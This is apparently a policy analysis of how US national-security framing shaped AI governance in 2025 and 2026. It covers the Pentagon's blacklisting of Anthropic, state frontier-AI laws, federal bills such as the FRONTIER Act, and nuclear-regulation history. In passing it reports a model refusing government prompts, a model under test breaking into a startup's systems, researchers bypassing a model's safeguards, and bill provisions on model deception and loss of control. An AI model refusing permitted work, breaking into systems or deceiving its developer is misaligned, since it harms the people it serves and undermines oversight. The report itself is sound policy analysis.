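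In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits.

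Both of these threats would free the military from needing Anthropic's consent, one by removing the company as a supplier and the other by removing the limits it set. Lin thought the threats contradictory because one treats Anthropic as a danger and the other as essential, and they do contradict each other as descriptions of the company.

Anthropic still refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the military and some others up to six months. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The formal letters arrived on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei and written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

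### Two designations and two rulings

The two letters cited different statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
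| First ruling | 26 March: the judge suspends the designation | 8 April: the judges refuse to suspend it |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |

Section 3252 lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems if "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" them. Lin held that Congress meant covert acts, and that openly insisting on a contract term is not one. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's only remaining ground was its distrust of Anthropic, which officials had linked to the company's statements in the press. Lin therefore found that officials had retaliated against protected speech.

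She also found that the department had skipped required steps. The secretary must determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered. Hegseth asserted that none was available without discussing any alternative. The department's own rules assign the risk assessment to its under secretary for intelligence, not to the official negotiating the contract.

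The D.C. Circuit majority accepted the government's fear of what Judge Gregory Katsas called "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). A model's training or built-in safeguards could make it refuse a request at a bad moment, even without a hidden switch. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. However, any company's model could do this, and the military tests models before deploying them. The two disputed limits were contract terms, which don't make a model refuse anything.

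Much of the disagreement between the courts concerns deference. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the D.C. Circuit, in refusing to suspend the designation, weighed financial harm to "a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two judges at the May hearing suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in the vendor were enough to justify the designation. By that reasoning, an official could designate almost any AI supplier they distrusted. Anthropic calls this "virtually unchecked power" in its petition for a rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

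Anthropic filed the petition on 13 October, and it was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because that court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a short record. For now, the section 4713 designation stands. Lin has struck down the other designation and blocked both Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic.

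A win on rehearing might not bring back the military's business. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described the department's plans to finish switching to other suppliers, and even Lin said that the department could choose any vendor it liked. Still, Anthropic got rulings on the substance of both designations within seven months, which a company fighting an export letter cannot count on.

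### Who should decide on lawful uses

The department bases its case on democratic authority. Congress makes the laws on war and surveillance, an elected president commands the forces, and a company's executives answer to neither voters nor soldiers. If every supplier added its own prohibitions, an operation that used several models would have to follow several companies' rules. Few officers would accept having to ask a supplier for an exception during a missile attack, but Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get one.

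Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes a Pentagon spokesman as saying the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If so, the dispute was about authority rather than any planned use. But Anthropic's limits would then have constrained the military little, and the spokesman's assurance isn't binding.

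Amodei agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He defended the limit on weapons by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight without human control. A supplier of aircraft parts might likewise refuse to certify a part for loads it wasn't built to carry. The argument about Claude's reliability is a technical claim that the military can test, and it should weaken as models improve.

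On surveillance, he argued that existing law did not anticipate AI. Agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements from data brokers without a warrant, and a model could combine millions of them into personal profiles. His argument is a political judgement about a gap in the law, and the department has a good case that a company shouldn't be the one to fill it.

Congress could fill the gap, but until it does, the executive branch, which is also the customer, writes many of the rules that an "all lawful uses" clause depends on. Hegseth can revise Directive 3000.09 himself, and Trump abolished the NSM-25 list with a signature. In practice, leaving the decision to elected government means leaving much of it to the executive. The argument that elected government should decide also gives the department a good reason to buy from another company, which Anthropic offered to help with, but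 not to punish Anthropic for declining.

### Whether other companies gave way

Within hours of the ban on Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon's classified systems. Under the terms OpenAI published, the department may use the company's models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After public criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said that the contract refers to the rules in force at signing, so later changes to those rules would not loosen the contract's limits.

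In a memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the business, but he had a point about weapons. The 2023 directive requires appropriate human judgment but doesn't ban autonomous weapons, so a clause tied to it forbids little. The added surveillance clause, however, suggests that a company could still negotiate some limits if it accepted the lawful-use formula.

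The larger changes in company policy came before the designation. OpenAI dropped its blanket ban on military use in January 2024, and in February 2025 Google abandoned its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Hegseth also told Amodei before the designation that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. The designation cannot have caused any of this. Competition for contracts is a simpler explanation, and some executives may also have come to think that helping the military was right.

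There is some evidence that the government's measures against Anthropic frightened other companies. More than a hundred corporate customers asked Anthropic about the measures, and one partner replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told Judge Lin that their members worried about similar treatment, though they were trying to persuade the court. But most of this evidence concerns the risk of doing business with Anthropic or of arbitrary punishment, and does not identify a company that removed a limit on use.

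A company that accepts the lawful-use clause might want the contract or might fear the designation, so the signature alone can't distinguish the motives. Other evidence could:

- **Exposure:** A company with little to earn from the military, but many customers among defence contractors, would have more reason to fear a designation than to seek a sale. If such companies dropped their limits, deterrence would be the better explanation.
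- **Drafts:** Contract drafts from before and after 27 February would show whether a company had defended a limit and then given it up.
- **Court rulings:** Fear should have eased after Lin's August ruling and returned after the D.C. Circuit's in September, while the value of military contracts stayed much the same. The rulings came only four weeks apart, however, and contracts take longer than that to negotiate.

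Much of this evidence is not public. The Intercept had to sue to obtain the military contracts that Biddle (2026) describes in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. If a new company is deterred from ever proposing a limit, there may also be no documents to obtain. The two motives have been even harder to separate since June, because NSPM-11 makes compliance with its policies a condition of keeping the business.

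There is strong evidence that the government punished Anthropic over its two limits, but only weak evidence that this changed other companies' terms. Anthropic kept both limits despite the punishment.

### Private limits where the law is silent

Anthropic's limits, like a company's voluntary promises, are not civilian regulation, because the company can withdraw them and no outsider can enforce them. They also do not restrict development or release, because the military already has the model. Removing the limits would not directly speed up the training of the next model.

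The fate of suppliers' limits on military AI matters because few public rules cover the same subjects. European law excludes military AI, and no American statute specifically prohibits fully autonomous weapons. The other constraints are general laws, such as the law of war, and policies that the executive can change alone. A supplier's contract may therefore be the only specific limit that officials cannot rewrite by themselves.

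In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would put the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If this became law, the defence secretary could no longer remove the standard by revising a directive, and a company that insisted on it would only be asking the military to obey the law. The word "appropriate" would still leave the secretary a good deal of discretion.

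## Congress and the states, 2025 to 2026

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to President Trump's tax and spending bill. It would have barred states and cities from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy and general laws that treated AI like any other technology. Congress had no federal rules ready to replace the state ones, so frontier developers would have faced almost no civilian rules written for AI.

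Supporters argued that American companies could not stay ahead of China while following fifty sets of rules. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, added that a single national standard would help companies build technology for the military. The House passed the bill by one vote on 22 May. The vote is weak evidence that the security argument persuaded anyone, because members were mainly voting on taxes and health spending. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, later said she hadn't known the clause was there.

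The Senate was using a budget procedure that lets a bill pass by a simple majority but excludes provisions with no real effect on the budget. Senator Ted Cruz therefore made the moratorium a condition for receiving federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with exemptions for child safety and then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

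In securitization theory, supporters made a securitizing move and the enabling audience rejected it. The vote margin overstates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium after the compromise collapsed. Most opponents did not deny that there was a race with China. Forty state attorneys general and seventeen Republican governors defended the states' power to protect their residents, especially children.

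House leaders considered adding a similar provision to the annual defence bill that autumn, but gave up in early December for lack of support.

### The December 2025 order and the Colorado case

Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which describes a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI and treats state regulation as an obstacle to winning it. The order is a better example of a security argument against civilian rules than his deregulatory order of January 2025, which mentioned no adversary.

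The order created a Justice Department task force to sue states over burdensome AI laws and threatened to withhold federal money from states that kept them, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). It also asked officials to draft a federal law preempting state AI laws, with exceptions for child safety, computing infrastructure and states' own AI purchases.

A president can't repeal a state law by executive order. The task force has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, and Congress had passed no statute on frontier AI.

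The order singled out Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. In April 2026 the Justice Department intervened in a lawsuit against the act by Elon Musk's company xAI. The department argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, an argument unrelated to China or national security.

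Colorado's legislature repealed the challenged act in May, before it took effect. The replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is narrower and drops the requirement for risk-management programmes, as Mills notes. Federal pressure may have hastened the repeal, but the legislature had already postponed the act once, and Governor Jared Polis had expressed reservations when he signed it. The repealed act addressed decisions affecting job applicants and borrowers, not the dangers of frontier models.

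### The state laws on frontier models

California, New York and Illinois enacted frontier AI laws after the Senate rejected the moratorium. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, including publishing a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report dangers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

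New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same revenue threshold but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that the state had opened registration for covered companies.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act about a week after Trump's December order, despite its threat of lawsuits. The version that the legislature had passed in June 2025 would also have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul removed that ban, a true control on release, through ordinary bargaining with the legislature, and brought the act close to California's.

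Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, effective at the start of 2027. The law requires developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, with audits beginning in 2028.

States have continued to add rules. In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws creating state systems to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Florida has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If Florida succeeds, it will have imposed a control on AI development, which neither Congress nor the Commerce Department has done.

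State lawmaking was not displaced. The California and New York laws are civilian checks, judged by who decides and by what procedure, but they mainly require companies to disclose what they are doing, and neither lets an official stop a model.

### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of a federal law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) covers subjects as distant from each other as school lessons and data-centre cooling, but its first part concerns frontier models. It contains the following main provisions:

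- A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a large developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million, as in California.
- A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways. These include helping to make a weapon and escaping its developer's control.
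- Licensed private organisations would check whether developers followed the law and whether their precautions were adequate. The test of adequacy is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would gain a basis in statute, so a commerce secretary could no longer abolish it.
- Employees who report dangers would have protection from retaliation.

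A bipartisan draft AI bill would have preempted state laws on model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Seven weeks later, Obernolte introduced a bill covering only frontier models. He introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July with five original cosponsors, including Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three groups, and larger developers must also meet the requirements for smaller ones.

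| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has begun training a model that uses more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly outside audit; summarize the risks of internal use every three months |
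| Very large frontier developer | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its precautions are adequate, with reports at least every six months |

Most violations would cost up to $1 million a day. The Commerce Department would write the detailed rules through notice and comment, the ordinary procedure that export controls avoid. State attorneys general could receive the reports and sue to enforce the duties. Auditors and verifiers could not veto a release, but a verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

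The bill would let the department raise the thresholds but not lower them, although better training methods may let developers build dangerous models with less computing power. It would not count a company with huge spending but hardly any revenue as large, so a well-funded laboratory that kept its models for internal use could avoid the audits.

The July bill's definition of an incident oddly leaves out failures of a model's risk-mitigation measures, all of which the June draft counted. It lists theft of or tampering with the weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and some kinds of deception by a model against its developer. No one has reported that any of these occurred when Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, so the event that led to the June export controls would probably not have been reportable under the July bill.

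The preemption clause would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and enforce general laws. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI policy organisation, praised the narrower scope in a statement on Capitol Releases. However, the clause has no expiry date, whereas the June version would have lasted three years. The bill doesn't define "new", so lawyers could dispute whether California's existing duties would survive.

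### Who could stop a model

The most important addition in July was a power to issue emergency orders, which would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Unlike the June executive order and the export letter to Anthropic, this would be a control on development.

The secretary can first issue a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination and lasts at most 45 days. The developer usually gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger is too imminent. It can request a hearing within 10 days, and the secretary must rule on the request within 30 days of receiving it. To continue the restriction, the secretary must issue a final order with written findings, publish it with any necessary redactions, and make a new finding every 90 days.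 Violating either order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could face up to ten years in prison.

A final order could be challenged in the federal trial court in Washington, under the usual standard of whether the decision was arbitrary or unlawful. The FRONTIER Act would also make this procedure the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if the government used another procedure to do so.

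Had the bill been law in June, the Commerce Department would have had to conclude that Fable 5 could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Anthropic could have replied that weaker models offered the same help, because the bill counts help with weapons only if it isn't publicly available. Officials would have had to give the company their preliminary reasons and the criteria for lifting the order, and send Congress a copy within three days.

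The controls on Fable 5 lasted only 18 days. The secretary need not publish a provisional order, and courts could review it only on constitutional grounds until a final order existed. The government could therefore repeat the June shutdown without facing an ordinary lawsuit. It could also try to avoid the procedure by giving a different reason. The June letter cited the danger of use by foreign military intelligence, and a later letter could cite only that danger.

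Two other bills would involve the NSA instead. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced one of them, the American AI Security Act, on 18 September. According to Mills, it would require developers of powerful models to give the NSA full access before release, so that the agency could test whether the models helped with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The bill would make the voluntary review in Trump's June order mandatory and extend it beyond cyber capabilities.

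PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) summarizes a bill by Senator Mark Warner that would require developers to give the NSA their model weights at least 21 days before release or face fines of at least $100,000 a day. The bill would also create a risk board within NIST, the civilian standards agency. Congress would make the rule, but an intelligence agency would carry out much of it. The weights would need very good protection, since a thief who broke into the NSA might find every new American frontier model there.

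Anthropic wrote a weaker proposal and circulated it privately in Congress until Politico published it on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would not require evaluators to have a licence and would override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

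| Proposal | Who could act against a model | What they would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary, with court review of final orders | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk for up to 45 days, then a written finding |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA would test the model before release | Nothing; the duty to give access would apply automatically |
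| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | An imminent catastrophic risk |

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft use the same standard, but only Anthropic's draft would make the government go to court before stopping a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would usually have to hear the company first, but could act at once if the danger was too close to wait. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay available while the government made its case to a judge. That would protect a company against a mistaken or vindictive order, but it could be too slow for a model that was already helping attackers. The delay might be short if the evidence was ready, since a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day.

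None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord on frontier model safety. According to Lau and colleagues, the companies promised to maintain internal controls and dedicated oversight teams, hire independent external auditors, and have an independent committee review the auditors' findings.

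The accord's commitments resemble parts of the FRONTIER Act but are voluntary, so a company that ignored them would not break any AI law or owe a daily fine. Existing consumer protection law might apply if the company had misled its customers about its safety practices, but enforcing it would require a separate case.

At the launch, Vice President Vance praised working with companies rather than regulating them, presenting the accord as an alternative to regulation in general. Ten days earlier, Trump had promised that his administration would "not in any way hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups had already argued, in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, that voluntary agreements would fall short without binding federal standards. They asked for mandatory independent audits and for states to keep the right to go further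 than Congress.

Voluntary restraint had some effect that month. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and announced three days later that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. No federal or state statute had slowed a frontier developer as much. However, OpenAI could resume whenever it liked, and voluntary restraint carries a legal risk. After Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to slow down, four customers of AI companies filed a proposed class action alleging that the leading developers had broken antitrust law by coordinating. A company would have a much better defence if a statute had required it to slow down.

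### Crowding out or prompting legislation

Security framing may have made Congress less likely to pass AI laws in these two years. Trump had an export power and a voluntary review, and later an accord, so he had little need for a law that would limit his discretion. Members of Congress who disliked regulation could cite these measures as a reason to wait. Alternatively, security events may have prompted Congress to draft laws it would not otherwise have drafted. The order of events helps somewhat in choosing between these explanations.

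| Event | Legislation that followed |
|---|---|
| 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | 4 June: the Great American AI Act draft |
| 12 to 30 June: export controls on Anthropic's models | 23 July: the FRONTIER Act |
| July: an OpenAI model under test breaks into a startup's systems | July: the AI Kill Switch Act |
| September: an Anthropic researcher resigns and companies disclose more break-ins | September: Senate negotiations and the American AI Security Act |
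| 29 September: the voluntary accord | 19 November: a bipartisan House outline |

The first row is misleading because ordinary lawmaking on frontier AI was under way before the government restricted any model. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the sponsors of the draft Great American AI Act mentioned that week's executive order and noted that many people were asking whether the law could keep up. But their draft is dated the morning of 2 June, so they must have written most of it before Trump signed the order. Parts of it are much older. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists bipartisan bills that the sponsors incorporated, one of them from 2024. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* also says that Illinois's bill passed shortly before the order.

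The second row is much better evidence that events prompted legislation, because the text changed in ways that fit those events. The June draft's table of contents has no section on emergency orders, while the July bill's longest enforcement provisions cover them and are meant to make them the president's only route. The sponsors also added cyberweapons to a list that had named only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The dispute over Fable 5 had been about a possible cyberweapon. Obernolte had also signed the June letter asking Lutnick for his criteria. This doesn't prove his motives, but the exclusivity clause is hard to explain without the export controls.

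Rep. Ted Lieu cited both the OpenAI break-in and the White House's restrictions on new models as reasons for his AI kill switch bill (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House AI kill switch bill unveiled OpenAI hack raises alarms*). LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reported that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a safety bill, though Cruz had led the fight for the moratorium a year earlier. People close to the talks attributed the effort largely to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence.

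Coxon was warning about the technology itself, not about a foreign enemy or a particular cyberweapon. Framing AI as dangerous can thus prompt legislation without involving security agencies. The same talks could still reduce civilian control at the state level. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a September draft would have overridden state AI laws while creating a power to block unsafe models and a duty of care, meaning a legal duty to take reasonable precautions.

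The first reading better fits the record on passing bills, which is much harder than drafting them. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their testing bill in mid-September. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Fast-tracking normally needs the consent of every senator, so this does not show how a majority would have voted. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) linked the lack of consensus to Trump's continued opposition to regulation.

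Trump's stated reasons don't fit well with the idea that security measures crowded out legislation, though. He called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" that September and accused Democrats of stirring up concern. A president who thought emergency powers made a statute unnecessary would be more likely to stress the danger than to deny it. His opposition looks more like a preference for light regulation, which he had before any model was restricted. Congress had also failed to pass a general law on frontier AI in 2023 and 2024, so its failure to pass one in 2026 isn't enough by itself to show that security measures were the cause.

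Drafting continued after the accord. On 19 November, three House members from both parties published another plan in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

The bills' fate in the next Congress should be more informative. The crowding-out reading would gain support if members dropped bills they had backed and cited the accord or the classified review as the reason, or if Congress preempted the state laws in the name of beating China and replaced them with only voluntary duties. A statute that passed soon after a new incident and kept limits on the executive, such as the exclusivity clause, would support the view that security events prompt legislation. If the bills stall over preemption, as the moratorium did, the old dispute between Washington and the states will be the better explanation.

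## Nuclear technology: how far control returned to civilian politics

The American restrictions on AI models are too recent to show whether control that moves to the executive for security reasons later returns to legislatures, courts and states. Atomic energy has an eighty-year record. The US government treated it as a matter of survival from the start, and ordinary political checks returned to parts of it over the following decades, at very different speeds.

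### Civilian control in 1946

The Army ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, and expected to shape what came next. In the last weeks of the war, military lawyers drafted the May-Johnson bill with help from the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant. Critics thought the bill gave the military too much power over the technology, according to the historical summary *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Project scientists who were unhappy with the Army lobbied against it, and President Truman had withdrawn his support by the end of 1945, as the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) recounts in *Liminal 1946*. Brien McMahon, a first-term senator, proposed an alternative with a civilian commission and, at first, no secrecy provisions.

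In February 1946 General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, leaked that a defector had exposed a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Groves was not very worried about the ring, because he had kept the Canadians away from anything he considered important, but the story badly damaged the campaign against secrecy. By April, McMahon's bill had a strict secrecy clause and a committee through which the armed services could contest the commission's decisions. The House then added FBI checks on staff and the death penalty for the worst betrayals. The scientists resisted little, since by then they mainly wanted a law that kept the military from running everything. In the Copenhagen School's terms, Groves had made a securitizing move and Congress had accepted it.

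Truman signed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* on 1 August. It had four main parts:

- **A civilian commission.** The president appointed the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) with the Senate's consent, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.
- **A government monopoly.** The commission owned all plutonium and enriched uranium in the country, and every plant that could make enough of either for a bomb.
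- **Restricted data.** This category took in all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing their material, or using that material for power, unless the commission decided that publication was safe.
- **A joint committee of Congress.** Its nine senators and nine representatives received every atomic energy bill, and the commission had to keep them "fully and currently informed".

The secrecy clause made atomic information secret by law from the moment anyone created it, and the commission could only decide what to release. Lawyers later called such information "born secret". Usually, a document becomes secret only when an official decides that it is sensitive and stamps it. Wellerstein points out that the Army's bill would have left secrecy to ordinary military rules, so the civilian bill created the more sweeping system.

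Civilians controlled nuclear technology, but the public could see little of what they did. Civilians ran the Atomic Energy Commission, but the president decided each year how much bomb material it would produce, and it could make weapons only with his consent. If the armed services objected to a decision, they could appeal to him. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could learn what the commission was doing, but it worked largely in secret, so voters could not judge either body.

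The act also restrained companies far more than the government. Companies could not own any plutonium, which is as strict a development control as a legislature can impose. The government's stockpile grew from 9 warheads in 1946 to more than 31,000 in 1967.

Congress made the commission's actions subject to judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act, which was then seven weeks old. By contrast, it exempted export controls from the same review in 2018. The provision mattered little at first, because the government held a monopoly and there were few licence holders to sue the commission, but later licence holders could use it.

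### The Baruch Plan and secrecy at home

While Congress debated the bill, American officials were also proposing to give up the bomb. In a State Department report of March 1946, a group under David Lilienthal, with technical advice from the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, called for a United Nations authority that would control the world's uranium and inspect any plant using significant amounts of it. States could use atomic energy for peaceful purposes but could not build weapons, and the plan relied on guarding material rather than keeping secrets.

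Bernard Baruch, a financier Truman had appointed to negotiate, presented a modified version in June. Under his plan, no member of the Security Council could veto penalties for violations, and the United States would keep its bombs until the Soviet Union had proved that it was not building any. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a plan under which the Americans would disarm first and each state would police itself. In July the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll. By September Baruch was telling Truman that no agreement was in sight.

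Wellerstein doubts better American terms would have been enough, because Stalin was secretly building a bomb and real inspection would have required a far more open Soviet society. He also thinks later experience with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty vindicated many of Baruch's changes, which Oppenheimer had resented, because verification and punishment have been problems for arms control ever since.

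The 1946 act barred the commission from exchanging information on industrial uses with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Any later treaty would also have overridden conflicting parts of the act. An international agreement could therefore have loosened controls inside the United States, but the failure to reach one left them in place. The ban on exchanging information applied even to Britain, which had worked on the wartime bomb and tested its own in 1952.

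### Promoting and regulating reactors

Congress opened the technology to companies only eight years later, largely because of the Cold War. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) finds that forecasts of energy demand gave no urgent reason to build reactors, but officials feared falling behind. In 1953 commissioner Thomas Murray warned of a "nuclear power race" and predicted that countries short of energy would drift towards the Soviet Union if it won. President Eisenhower and others also wanted to show that atomic energy had peaceful uses.

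The security framing that had justified a monopoly in 1946 thus helped to end it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own reactors under licence and gave them access to much of the technical data. It also left the commission with three tasks: making weapons, promoting nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock, who were historians at the commission's regulatory successor, call these tasks incompatible in a single agency. They think that by giving priority to weapons and promotion, the commission gradually damaged its credibility as a regulator and weakened public confidence in its safety programmes.

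Officials at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) worried openly about regulating too much. Willard Libby, a commissioner, said in 1955 that the great hazard was that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History* describes an effort to protect the public without excessive requirements that would hold back the industry. Nobody had enough experience with power reactors to say which rules were excessive, so the AEC licensed them in two steps. A company could start building once it gave "reasonable assurance" of safety, and settle the remaining questions before it received permission to operate.

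An early case showed how promoting nuclear power could affect safety decisions. In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses, on Lake Erie in Michigan. The commission granted the construction permit despite reservations from its panel of outside safety experts. The Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961, and in 1966 some of the reactor's fuel melted.

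The joint committee objected to that permit, but it seldom slowed the wider programme. In the same year two of its Democrats, Chet Holifield and Albert Gore, proposed that the commission itself build six pilot plants, and their supporters argued that the United States was falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union. The bill narrowly failed. The commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, also wanted more reactors quickly, but he preferred to leave construction to private companies.

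### Why states could not set stricter limits

Minnesota tried to regulate reactors more strictly than the Atomic Energy Commission did. In May 1969 its pollution agency gave Northern States Power a waste permit for a new reactor at Monticello, on the Mississippi. The permit limited radioactive releases to about two per cent of what the commission allowed, according to *Jurisdiction--Atomic Energy--Federal Pre-emption and State Regulation*, a note in the Michigan Law Review. The company said it could not run the plant economically under that limit, and sued.

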